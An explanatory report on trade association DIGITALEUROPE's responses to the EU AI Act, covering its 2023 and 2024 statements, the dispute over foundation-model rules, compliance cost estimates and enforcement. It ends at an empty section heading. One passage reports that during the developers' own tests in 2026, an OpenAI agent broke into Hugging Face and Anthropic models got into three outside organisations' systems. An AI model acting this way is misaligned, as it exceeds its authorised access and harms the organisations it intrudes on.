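# DIGITALEUROPE's reaction to the EU AI Act: the December 2023 agreement and the March 2024 Parliament vote

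## DIGITALEUROPE, the AI Act and the two statements

DIGITALEUROPE is a trade association in Brussels. It represents digital technology companies, and companies in other industries that depend on digital technology, to EU institutions. The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. On 8 December 2023, when negotiators reached a political agreement on the text, DIGITALEUROPE issued a statement objecting to rules for foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and used as the basis for many applications. It also warned about the cost of compliance. On 13 March 2024, when the European Parliament adopted the Act, it issued another statement asking for technical standards, practical help and fewer overlapping laws.

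### The association and its members

Two industry bodies, ECTEL and EUROBIT, merged in 1999 to form DIGITALEUROPE, then called EICTA. The makers of consumer electronics joined in 2001, and the association took its present name in 2009. Its director general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, spoke for it in both statements.

DIGITALEUROPE's members are companies and national trade associations, such as Germany's Bitkom. In November 2026 it counted 137 companies and 45 national associations as members, and through them more than 56,000 businesses. Its corporate members in September 2024 included Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, as well as European manufacturers such as Airbus, BMW and Siemens and Asian firms such as Huawei and Sony.

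The American firms' influence over the association is disputed. Corporate Europe Observatory, an NGO that campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes DIGITALEUROPE as a voice of "Big Tech". DIGITALEUROPE (2026) rejected the label, saying that large technology companies are a small part of its membership, that each member has one vote and that every company pays the same fee. DIGITALEUROPE's *Approval of budget 2026* (2025) puts two full memberships at €110,000, so one company's fee covers about half a percent of the planned income of €10.1 million. Equal votes are weaker evidence about influence, because they do not show which members draft the association's positions. The AI Act does matter to members, who ranked its implementation second among their priorities for 2026 in a survey by the association, behind the EU's wider plan to simplify its digital rules.

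That income also pays for events and outside projects, so it does not measure lobbying. The EU Transparency Register lists declared lobbying spending, but LobbyControl's *The EU’s 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) notes that registration is voluntary and that organisations report their own spending in broad bands. DIGITALEUROPE spent €1.25 million in 2021, according to Computer Weekly's *Tech sector spends nearly 100m a year lobbying the EU*. By October 2025 it was among the ten biggest spenders in the technology sector, and Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*, reported that its budget had grown by about €1.2 million in two years. These two figures cannot be added to give a current total, because they leave out any change between 2021 and 2023. DIGITALEUROPE also held 27 access badges to the EU institutions, compared with Google's 16,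 according to Marinescu (2025) in *Big Tech has allocated 151 million euros to undermine EU legislation*. In The Brussels Times' *Big Tech lobby spending hits new record in Brussels, claims report*, Bonefeld-Dahl attributed the association's growth to the digitalisation of European industries such as manufacturing, defence and healthcare.

### The Act's structure and timetable

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. The Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 14 June 2023, and its negotiators reached the political agreement with the member states' negotiators on 8 December. The Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, Agence Europe (2024) reported. The member states then formally endorsed it, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its duties starting in stages.

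Most of the Act sorts uses of AI by their risk of harm. It bans a few outright. *A lot of people aren't happy with Europe's new AI Act* (Meyer, 2023) lists social scoring, emotion recognition in the workplace and systems that exploit vulnerable people among the bans in the December deal. The Act's main requirements apply to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it has a listed sensitive use, such as screening job applicants, or if it is a product covered by certain safety laws, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. Its maker must manage risks, check the quality of training data, keep technical documentation and allow for human oversight. Before the system goes on sale, the maker must also carry out or obtain a conformity assessment, which checks the system against these requirements. A third group, which includes chatbots, mainly faces disclosure duties. Most other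 uses face hardly any new duties.

A separate set of rules covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, the final Act's term for roughly what people in 2023 called foundation models. These rules apply to the model regardless of how it is later used. Developers must supply technical documentation and a summary of the training content. Developers of GPAI models with systemic risk have extra duties, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Open-source models face lighter requirements.

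Most of these duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The deployer, which uses a system in its own work, has fewer. A company can be a provider regardless of its size or location. For example, an American company that sells a high-risk system in the EU is a provider. So is a 50-person software firm that builds a recruitment tool, which is a high-risk system, on a model that another company trained.

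### The statement of 8 December 2023

In DIGITALEUROPE's *A milestone agreement, but at what cost?* (2023), Bonefeld-Dahl first objected to the rules on foundation models. The association had supported a risk-based approach, which it took to mean regulating the uses of AI rather than the technology. She said a "last-minute attempt" to impose duties on foundation models had reversed this approach, since such duties apply before anyone has settled on a use. She did not say which duties went too far or address the possibility that a model might carry risks of its own.

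The rest of the complaint was about the cost of complying with the Act on top of other recent laws such as the Data Act, which governs access to data from connected products. Companies would spend on lawyers what they might have spent on AI engineers. Bonefeld-Dahl worried most about small and medium-sized software companies. The Act borrows its method from EU product-safety law, under which a manufacturer must show that a machine or a toy meets the requirements before selling it. Many software firms have never worked that way, and she said it would be "uncharted territory" for them. She wanted the EU to find a way to compensate companies for the burden.

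The association wrote that compliance would cost an SME of 50 people around €300,000, the only cost figure in the statement. It took the number from the study supporting the Commission's impact assessment, but did not break it down or say what kind of AI system such a company would have to be selling.

DIGITALEUROPE also conceded that the Act could, "if done right", be a positive force for the uptake of AI and for innovation in Europe. It expected the technical work of the following weeks to settle what remained open. Meyer, writing three days later, observed that hard details had yet to emerge, so any verdict on cost at that point could only be provisional.

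Other lobbies were harsher. Meyer quoted the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, a think tank with funding from large American technology companies, as saying that lawmakers should have paused legislation altogether. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which like DIGITALEUROPE has Amazon, Apple and Meta as members, predicted an exodus of European AI companies. But Jeannette Gorzala of the European AI Forum, which represents AI entrepreneurs, thought the provisions for smaller firms would strengthen European start-ups.

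### The statement of 13 March 2024

Three months later, DIGITALEUROPE (2024) greeted the Parliament's vote as the start of "a new era of European digital innovation". Bonefeld-Dahl was pleased to have one set of rules instead of 27 national ones, which helps companies that sell across the EU. She added that the Act would put burdens on European companies that companies elsewhere would not have. That is only partly right, since foreign providers must meet the same requirements for what they sell in the EU. But firms whose home market is Europe are at a disadvantage because they cannot grow first under lighter rules and comply with the Act later.

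She was particularly worried about healthcare, which was already heavily regulated and whose AI, she said, would now count as high-risk. She named two start-ups: Corti, a Danish company whose voice recognition helps medical staff make urgent decisions, and OnCompass, a Hungarian company that uses AI to find cancer in scans. Both were already expanding in the United States, and she asked how Europe could keep them. The examples show that such firms can go elsewhere, but they are poor evidence about the Act, which was not yet in force when the two companies began to expand. She also described the high-risk category too broadly. As adopted, it covers medical devices that need an outside assessment and a few listed uses, such as the triage of emergency patients, but not all hospital software.

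According to DIGITALEUROPE, only 3% of the world's AI unicorns (private start-ups worth at least a billion dollars) came from the EU, and private investment in AI was about 14 times higher in the United States and 5 times higher in China than in the EU. These figures also reflect a gap that opened before the Act applied to anyone.

Five requests followed:

1. **Use existing standards.** A harmonised standard is a European technical standard which, once the EU has cited it in its Official Journal, gives those who follow it a presumption of compliance. None existed yet for the Act. DIGITALEUROPE wanted the standards bodies to build on more than 100 global technology standards instead of starting from scratch.
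2. **Make compliance easy.** The association proposed an online portal, in all EU languages, where a company could find out its risk category. It also asked for more money for regulatory sandboxes, schemes in which companies test AI systems under a regulator's supervision, and for authorities to answer requests within three months.
3. **Align internationally.** The EU should agree with like-minded countries on such matters as the definition of AI and the handling of the data behind it.
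4. **Raise investment.** Here the association named completion of the capital markets union, the EU's project for a single market in investment, and better-coordinated tax incentives.
5. **Sort out overlapping laws.** Companies would have to navigate up to a dozen pieces of legislation, from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, to sectoral rules on medical devices and machinery. The Commission and the member states should remove overlaps and clashes between these and the Act.

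The third and fourth requests concern general technology policy and would make sense without the AI Act. None of the five requests was to reopen or postpone the Act, although resolving a conflict between two laws can require amending one of them.

### From June 2023 to March 2024

The March statement mentions neither foundation models nor the €300,000 figure. DIGITALEUROPE's *'A text we can work with'* (2023), published in response to the Parliament's adoption of its negotiating position, was milder than the December statement and already contained most of the March one. This suggests that the March statement did not reflect a softening or a new interest in implementation.

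| Subject | June 2023 | December 2023 | March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | "something we can work with" | "at what cost?" | Glad of one set of rules, but worried about extra burdens |
| General-purpose or foundation models | Deployers of high-risk uses should carry most duties | New rules upend the risk-based approach | Absent |
| Burden | Two extra assessments are unnecessary | Lawyers instead of engineers; €300,000 for an SME of 50 | Burdens that foreign firms escape; no cost figure |
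| Standards | Must exist by the time the Act applies | Absent | Build on existing global standards |
| Sandboxes | Access in every member state | Absent | More funding, answers within three months |
| International alignment | Shared standards and terms, starting with the US | Absent | Common definitions with like-minded countries |
| Investment | No regulation without an investment plan | Some compensation for the burden | Capital markets union, tax incentives |
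| Overlapping laws | Other EU law already covers sustainability | The Data Act adds to the load | A general clean-up |

In June, DIGITALEUROPE had also praised self-assessment, called the scope of the law more precise, and warned that national authorities would need many more AI experts. The two extra assessments it disliked concerned fundamental rights and sustainability. Four of its five March requests were already among its six June recommendations. The fifth, to sort out overlapping laws, was largely new, though related to its earlier complaint about sustainability rules.

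The December statement is therefore the exception. The association attributed its sharper tone to the foundation-model rules, although the Parliament's June text had already included duties for providers of such models. It did not explain why it had dropped the subject by March. Timing is a plausible explanation. In December the technical drafting was still to come and an objection might have changed the wording, whereas by 13 March the substance was fixed and only its application could still be influenced. The final wording may also have reassured some members. The omission of the subject from a short press statement is not evidence that the association had withdrawn its objection.

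### Other reactions to the vote

BusinessEurope, the confederation of national employers' federations, issued its own statement the same day. Its director general, Markus Beyrer, said that the Act "rightly maintains a risk-based framework" and prevents divergent national laws. His view of the framework is hard to reconcile with DIGITALEUROPE's claim in December that it had been upended. BusinessEurope (2024) was concerned instead with legal certainty. It said that so much depended on forthcoming secondary legislation and guidelines that companies could not tell how authorities would interpret the law, which they needed to know before investing.

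The warmest industry response came a day later, in the European AI Forum's *Plenary Vote on the AI Act in the European Parliament* (2024). The forum, an umbrella body for national AI associations with over 2,000 members, welcomed the vote because its members could finally prepare. Like DIGITALEUROPE, it wanted uniform standards and public effort on investment next. It warned of a "devastating missed opportunity" if the EU kept concentrating on regulation.

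Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, presented the vote as a defeat for lobbyists like these. He posted "Democracy one, Lobby zero", according to Brussels Signal's *‘Digital enforcer’ Breton takes a bow as European Parliament approves AI Act*. The Left group in the Parliament, by contrast, said the law put the interests of Big Tech ahead of citizens' safety, and Amnesty International called the Act a failure that offered only limited protection to marginalised people. Breton's claim is hard to reconcile with what the business groups published that week. All three found something to welcome in the Act and had moved on to how the EU would apply it.

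## The dispute over foundation-model rules

DIGITALEUROPE objected that rules for foundation models regulate a technology instead of its uses. Companies can build a translation app, a customer-service chatbot and a tool for screening job applicants on the same foundation model, but only the screening tool is a high-risk use.

### The case for regulating uses

DIGITALEUROPE had set out its position more fully in *Let’s give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023), a joint statement of 23 November, two weeks before the political agreement. In it, 33 representatives of the digital industry, most of them from national trade associations, asked negotiators to keep the Act's original focus on high-risk uses. They backed the governments that wanted to limit the duties on foundation models to transparency. They also wanted the law to help companies share information along the value chain, from the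 developer of a model to the firms that build on it, and to let them divide the responsibilities among themselves. They thought existing copyright law could deal with training data, since it lets rightsholders opt out of text and data mining. They opposed a separate category for "very capable" or "high-impact" models, arguing that it "cannot be measured and is not future proof".

The signatories had a good argument. A developer cannot foresee everything that others will do with a model, so requiring the developer to prevent harm is either vague or aimed at uses that may never happen. The high-risk rules already apply once someone builds a product for a sensitive purpose. The signatories also saw new European companies emerging in the field and feared that EU regulation would put them out of business before they could grow.

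But transparency duties on foundation models also apply regardless of how the models are used, so the signatories had accepted some regulation of the technology, and the disagreement was about how much.

Other associations made the same complaint after the deal. Bitkom (2023), the German association, objected that the Act would regulate general-purpose models "as a technology in themselves". It preferred codes of practice, which are easier to revise than a law, and regretted that the agreement left only a small part of the requirements to them. CCIA Europe, the European arm of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, predicted in *AI Act Negotiations Result in Half-Baked EU Deal* (2023) that strict duties on developers whose technology underpins many other products would slow innovation. DOT Europe (2023), which represents internet companies, also saw a significant departure from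 the risk-based approach. However, these bodies are not fully independent of DIGITALEUROPE. Bitkom is a member and signed the November statement, and CCIA Europe shares several large members with DIGITALEUROPE.

### The case for regulating models

A law that regulates only the uses of AI places responsibility for a model's safety on the companies least able to ensure it. A small firm that builds a recruitment tool on another company's model can test its own product and add filters, but it usually cannot inspect the training data, retrain the model or protect the developer's servers from theft. If the model has a dangerous flaw, every product built on it may inherit the flaw, and thousands of firms would each have to work around a problem that the developer could fix.

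Some risks are also unrelated to any intended use. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control among the large-scale harms that developers must address. Nobody sells a product to cause these harms, so a law that sorts products by purpose would miss them.

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small digital firms, welcomed rules for the largest models. According to DIGITAL SME's *The EU agrees on rules to support the uptake of trustworthy AI* (2023), strict regulation of these models would give smaller firms legal certainty when they build on them. The alliance expected the rules to cover only three companies at first, all American. It was more concerned with fair competition and its members' legal position than with dangerous capabilities.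 Its president, Oliver Grün, warned that the number of new EU laws could still hold back innovation. Even so, the alliance's reaction shows that small firms stood to gain from duties on model developers, a benefit that DIGITALEUROPE's December statement did not consider.

Incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 count against the view that risk lies only in how models are used. During the companies' own tests, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic models got into the systems of three outside organisations. No customer was using the models at the time. A Commission official quoted by Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, said the incidents highlighted the importance of monitoring by developers. It is less clear whether the Act covers such tests, because lawyers cited by Constantin (2026),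 in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, argue that its research exemption excludes them.

### Whether the rules were "last-minute"

The Commission's original proposal was meant to cover only applications. Policymakers decided to add the underlying foundation models after ChatGPT launched in late 2022, according to Bertuzzi's *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). White & Case's *Dawn of the EU's AI Act* (2023) traces the rules to the Parliament's June 2023 position, so DIGITALEUROPE had known about the duties for six months by the time of the December agreement. It had called the Parliament's text workable, while complaining of "late discussions on general-purpose systems" that might bring more companies into scope.

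The form of the rules was settled much later. In the autumn Spain, chairing the member states' negotiations, proposed a graduated approach with stricter rules for high-impact models. France, Germany and Italy rejected it in November. Their joint paper, quoted by TechInformed, placed the risks "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself", which is almost exactly DIGITALEUROPE's argument. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). Developers would have had to publish model cards, short technical descriptions of their models. Taylor Wessing (2023), a law firm, attributed the three governments' reversal to pressure from their domestic AI companies and thought the reversal could jeopardise the whole Act.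 The Commission then offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules.

The negotiators met again on 27 November and made no progress, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. Parliament was open to a code of conduct, but only alongside basic legal obligations for all foundation models and binding rules on cybersecurity, evaluation and testing for those with systemic risk. The Spanish presidency said it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct. Eleven days later the two sides agreed on two tiers of binding duties, with codes of practice as a way to meet them. This agreement was much closer to Parliament's position than to the three governments'.

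Bonefeld-Dahl's phrase therefore fairly describes the final two-tier design, but not the decision to regulate foundation models. The attempt to replace binding duties with self-regulation came just as late, and DIGITALEUROPE had supported the governments behind it.

### What model developers must do

Article 53 of the Act applies to all providers of GPAI models. As a rough guide, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate language, images or video. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for these models, the provider must:

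- keep technical documentation on the model's design, training, data and energy consumption, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules;
- give firms that build on the model the information they need to understand its capabilities and limitations;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

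Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model has systemic risk.

Most of this is transparency and information-sharing, which the November signatories had asked for. The copyright duties go further than they wanted, and the law assigns the responsibilities itself instead of leaving companies to divide them. Article 55 departs further from their request. It applies only to GPAI models with systemic risk, and it requires providers to make these models safer as well as describe them. Providers must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on.

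### Whether "high-impact" models can be measured

Under Article 51, a model faces the extra duties if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue in the notification that the model lacks such capabilities, but the extra duties apply unless the Commission accepts the argument.

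The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces the criteria the Commission must consider, which include the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training) and the size or quality of the data set. The model's autonomy and use of tools can also be decisive, according to the European Commission.

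The claim that the category "cannot be measured" was too strong. A developer can count computing operations in advance, whereas it can test capabilities only once a model exists. The law firm Pinsent Masons points to the Act's reasoning that training on this scale takes so much planning that providers should know beforehand whether they will cross the threshold.

But the number of operations measures how much computing went into a model, not what the model can do. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists three developments that weaken the link between the two. More efficient methods achieve the same results with less computing. Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, passes on abilities without most of the original computing. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, can add abilities late in training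 with comparatively little computing. A threshold can therefore miss a capable model that was trained with little computing. It can also catch models that are no longer near the frontier, and it will catch more of them over time if it stays fixed while the most advanced models improve.

The Act addresses both kinds of error. The European Commission can designate models that the threshold misses, and providers can contest the presumption for models that it wrongly catches. The Commission must also update the threshold when necessary. Yet the Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the law as of 27 July 2026, still shows 10^25, nearly two years after the Act entered into force. This makes the signatories' other complaint, that the category was "not future proof", the stronger one.

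Industry has not settled on an alternative. In 2025 BSA, a software lobby, urged the Commission to use a model's core capabilities instead of computing power to decide which models count as general-purpose at all. Regulators would then have to measure capability directly, which the November signatories had thought impossible.

### The Code of Practice and enforcement

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, while providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Three weeks earlier the Commission had published a voluntary code, described in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Independent experts drafted its three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to models with systemic risk. Providers that follow the code can use it to demonstrate compliance, which those that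 do not sign must do by other means. This gives industry some of the flexibility that Bitkom had wanted, but the law still sets the duties.

Twelve digital associations found the third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice too cumbersome, particularly on reporting, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reported that seven members of the Parliament who had worked on the Act complained that the same draft made it voluntary to assess various risks to fundamental rights and democracy.

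Euronews (2025) counted 26 companies among the first to sign the code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). Amazon, Microsoft and Meta all belong to DIGITALEUROPE, so its members were divided. The European developers Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha also signed. This is only weak evidence against the fear of regulating such companies out of existence, because the law binds them whether they sign or not.

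The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, order a provider to reduce risks, and have a model withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with providers as still the preferred first step. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first requests on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in October that the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used, Constantin reported.

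Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Digital Omnibus on AI, the July 2026 law that amended the Act, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems but kept the August 2026 date for GPAI models. The EU is therefore enforcing its rules on models before its main rules on high-risk uses. This is an odd result for DIGITALEUROPE, which wanted the law to focus on uses, but the association had itself campaigned for the postponement.

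### DIGITALEUROPE's later position

By 2026 the association's public campaign focused on the high-risk rules. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), in *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification*, asked legislators to deal with the deadlines first and then assess whether the Act works in practice. Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, called for a postponement and for lighter treatment of AI in products such as machinery and medical devices. She did not ask for changes to the duties on providers of general-purpose AI.

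She wrote that employees at a large European car company were producing 300 new apps a week on a platform the company had built for automating specialist tasks. Under the Act, she argued, each app could count as a new generative AI model and would then need its own documentation.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published eight months earlier, support the opposite view. An app that runs on a model is not itself a model. A firm that builds an existing model into its own system without modifying it has only the duties that apply to AI systems, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*, which discusses the draft version.

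A firm that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change is significant. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^23 operations, the Commission's rough minimum for a general-purpose model, that means more than 3 × 10^22 operations for each app. For a model at the systemic-risk threshold, the figure is 100 times higher. Employees who automate office tasks are unlikely to train a model at all, let alone on this scale 300 times a week. Even a firm that exceeded the one-third mark would have to document only its modification.

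Two details give Bonefeld-Dahl's claim a little support. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The rules can also apply to a model that never leaves the company, because the European Commission treats a model as placed on the market if the company uses it internally for processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights. But both points matter only if an employee has created a new model. An app could still be a high-risk system, for example if it ranked job applicants, but the duties would then follow from its use, which is the approach DIGITALEUROPE has always favoured.

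## The dispute over compliance costs

DIGITALEUROPE's other objection in its December 2023 statement was cost. Its figure of around €300,000 for an SME of 50 people comes from a real estimate, but it is near the top of the range for companies that provide a high-risk system and have no quality management system (QMS). A QMS is the set of documented procedures a company uses to control how it designs, tests and monitors its products. Without those two conditions, the figure seems to apply to any small company that works with AI.

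### Where the €300,000 comes from

The figure had already appeared two weeks earlier in the joint statement of 23 November, where DIGITALEUROPE and the other signatories warned that placing a single "AI-enabled product" on the market could cost an SME of 50 people "well over €300,000". They cited page 153 of the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. CEPS, a Brussels think tank, wrote the study with the consultancies ICF and Wavestone in late 2020. The Commission had not yet published a draft law, so they based their cost estimates on the outline in an earlier policy paper.

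Page 153 gives a range of €216,000 to €319,000 for one product in its first year. "Well over €300,000" was therefore an exaggeration, and "around €300,000" describes only the upper part of the range.

The numbers come from one person, Koen Cobbaert, a health software expert at Philips. In two interviews, he explained what it would cost a 100-person company to bring one medical device to the EU market. CEPS and its partners thought the medical device sector was a good guide because it already had some AI software and similar risks. They presented the numbers at a workshop, where six of 11 respondents considered them the most realistic estimates.

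To adapt the numbers to smaller companies, CEPS and its partners used a simple formula:

total cost = fixed cost + variable cost × (staff ÷ 100)

They assumed that half of most set-up and audit costs is fixed and the other half grows with the number of staff. They treated yearly upkeep as entirely fixed, at €9,000 for an outside audit and €62,400 for a full-time employee to look after the QMS. As a result, a company with 50 staff would pay only about a fifth less in its first year than one with 100.

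The estimate leaves out legal advice and the cost of delayed market entry. CEPS and its partners separately costed the engineering work needed to meet the Act's requirements, such as work on training data. They also reported that companies and assessment bodies regarded the estimates as notional.

Other parts of the estimate overstate the cost for many companies. Between €60,000 and €88,000 of the first-year total is for outside audits and reviews. Under the Act as adopted, providers of most listed uses, such as recruitment tools, carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so they can avoid much of this expense.

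A later estimate is of a similar size. Pellegrino's *The AI Act* describes a model by the firm Intellera Consulting, based on an AI provider with 150 employees and €23.2 million in revenue. Compliance would cost the provider €301,200 (1.3% of revenue), or €229,444 if it used the EU's publicly supported testing and innovation centres. But the estimate depends heavily on the method. When Intellera calculated costs as a share of the market value of the company's AI, it got about €4 million for the same company.

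### Three companies of 50 people

The table applies the study's formula to three companies with 50 employees and one product each. Amounts are rounded, and the five-year totals include upkeep for every year.

| Cost | High-risk product, no QMS | High-risk product, existing QMS | Product not high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMS set-up or upgrade, training and documents | €63,000–123,000 | €7,000 | None |
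| Information security system | €23,000 | €23,000 | None |
| Outside audits of both systems | €49,000–73,000 | €49,000–73,000 | None |
| Product documentation and outside review | €10,000–28,000 | €10,000–28,000 | None |
| One year's upkeep | €71,000 | €71,000 | None |
| **First year** | **€216,000–319,000** | **€159,000–202,000** | **None** |
| **Five years** | **about €500,000–605,000** | **about €445,000–490,000** | **None** |

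A company that already has a QMS may pay far less than this. CEPS and its partners wrote that such a company would employ someone to look after its QMS anyway, but they still included the €62,400 salary in their totals. Without that salary, the cost is €97,000 to €140,000 in the first year and €133,000 to €176,000 over five years.

DIGITALEUROPE's figure is a fair warning for companies without a QMS, and the burden is heaviest on the smallest firms. By the same formula, a start-up of ten people would pay €177,000 to €252,000 in its first year, or €18,000 to €25,000 per employee, compared with €4,300 to €6,400 per employee at a company of 50. It would also need most of the money before it had sold anything. CEPS and its partners themselves warned that the cost of a QMS could act as an entry barrier in lightly regulated industries, and some of the companies they consulted said they might avoid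 regulated AI altogether. This supports Bonefeld-Dahl's worry about software firms that have never dealt with product law.

### How many companies would pay

The Commission thought very few companies would face the full cost. One of its officials told Tech Monitor in 2021 that building a quality management system (QMS) from scratch would be a "truly exceptional case", because most of the companies concerned already came under product-safety law and had such systems. That is plausible for makers of medical devices, but less so for firms that sell recruitment or exam-marking software. According to the Commission's own study, SMEs would also be less likely than large companies to have a QMS.

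The number also depends on how many AI systems are high-risk. CEPS and its partners assumed 10%, and the Commission expected 5% to 15%. Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, objected in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* that the definition was too broad for the 10% assumption, and asked for a substitute assessment. A German study from 2025 assumed that 10% to 20% of the EU's AI companies develop high-risk systems, which would leave at least 80% with none of the costs in the table.

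Companies may still find it hard to tell which group they belong to. Some that are not high-risk may pay for certification anyway, because their customers expect it or because they want to be safe.

### The Center for Data Innovation's paper

The best-known cost estimate, €31 billion over five years, came from a 2021 paper by the Center for Data Innovation. The center belongs to the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation (ITIF), the think tank that wanted lawmakers to pause legislation in December 2023. The paper, which Mueller summarised in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, also estimated that AI investment would fall by almost 20% and that a small business with a turnover of €10 million would pay up to €400,000 in compliance costs for one high-risk product, or about 40% of its profits.

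CEPS answered two months later in CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021). It was replying to the center, more than two years before DIGITALEUROPE's statement, and it disputed these parts of the paper:

- **The €31 billion.** Mueller had applied a 17% compliance cost to all AI investment. The 17% was meant for high-risk systems only, and only for companies that met none of the requirements already.
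- **The share of the economy that is high-risk.** Mueller had counted whole sectors, such as education and health, which make up about 35% of the economy. The Act covers only particular uses within them, such as assessing students.
- **The €400,000 for a small business.** CEPS pointed to its original estimate of €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a QMS and assess one product, plus €71,400 a year. Only providers of high-risk systems that had no QMS would pay all of this.

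CEPS was clearly right about the €31 billion. Its study with ICF and Wavestone put the total cost to the EU economy at about €1.5 billion in 2025, compared with Mueller's €10.9 billion. CEPS's third objection was weaker, because the €400,000 is the top of its own range plus a year's upkeep, a total the study itself gives. The mistake was to apply that figure to a small business, since the estimate was for a company of 100 people.

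Mueller also had a reasonable reply on the QMS. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Commission staff left the cost of a QMS out of their impact assessment because most companies already had one, and staff thought including the cost would be "misleading". According to Tech Monitor, Mueller answered that this would favour established firms over new ones, and that the Commission should offer to reimburse companies if it really believed they would have nothing to pay.

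CEPS did not address the predicted fall in investment. But Mueller had derived it from the deterrent effect of compliance costs, so if the estimated costs were too high, the predicted fall was probably too large. DIGITALEUROPE nevertheless still cited the prediction in *AI omnibus* (2026), a press release of 7 May that mentioned a projected "near-20% reduction in AI investment" and gave the center's paper as its source.

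Bonefeld-Dahl had used the same 20% in an article that March. The €31 billion in her headline and her figure of "up to 40% of profits" also match Mueller's. Yet in the same article she gave DIGITALEUROPE's own estimate of the cost of complying with the AI Act, €3.3 billion a year. That is less than a third of Mueller's figure for 2025 and a small fraction of the €60.2 billion a year she attributed to cybersecurity rules.

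### DIGITALEUROPE's interviews with start-ups

The association had also gathered its own evidence. For DIGITALEUROPE's *Sandboxing the AI Act*, the research firm Savanta interviewed nine start-ups and SMEs between 2 March and 20 April 2023. DIGITALEUROPE chose them from nominees for its Future Unicorn Award. The companies included the German model developer Aleph Alpha, the Estonian identity-checking firm Veriff and the British chip designer Graphcore. Most were represented in the interviews by their chief executive.

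All nine expected extra costs, but they could not say how much. About two-thirds had only a basic knowledge of the proposal, and many did not know which risk category their products would fall into. One had to revise its earlier view that its systems were not high-risk. The nine thought the greatest cost to small firms would be the time of staff who would otherwise be developing products. About half expected compliance to take six to 12 months, and others expected longer.

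Companies disagreed about how the Act would affect their competitiveness. Some thought compliance would give them an advantage over foreign rivals, and many expected it to improve their reputation with customers. Companies that expected to be classed as high-risk were much more worried. Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha said investors were pushing the company to focus on the American market first.

Nine companies picked by an association cannot represent the industry, and DIGITALEUROPE itself called the numbers "indicative only". The interviews also took place before the text was final, so they recorded expectations. They are more useful as an account of what worried small firms than as evidence of cost. DIGITALEUROPE concluded from them that nobody could yet calculate the full cost of compliance. Six months later it published the €300,000 figure without that warning.

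### The higher figures of 2026

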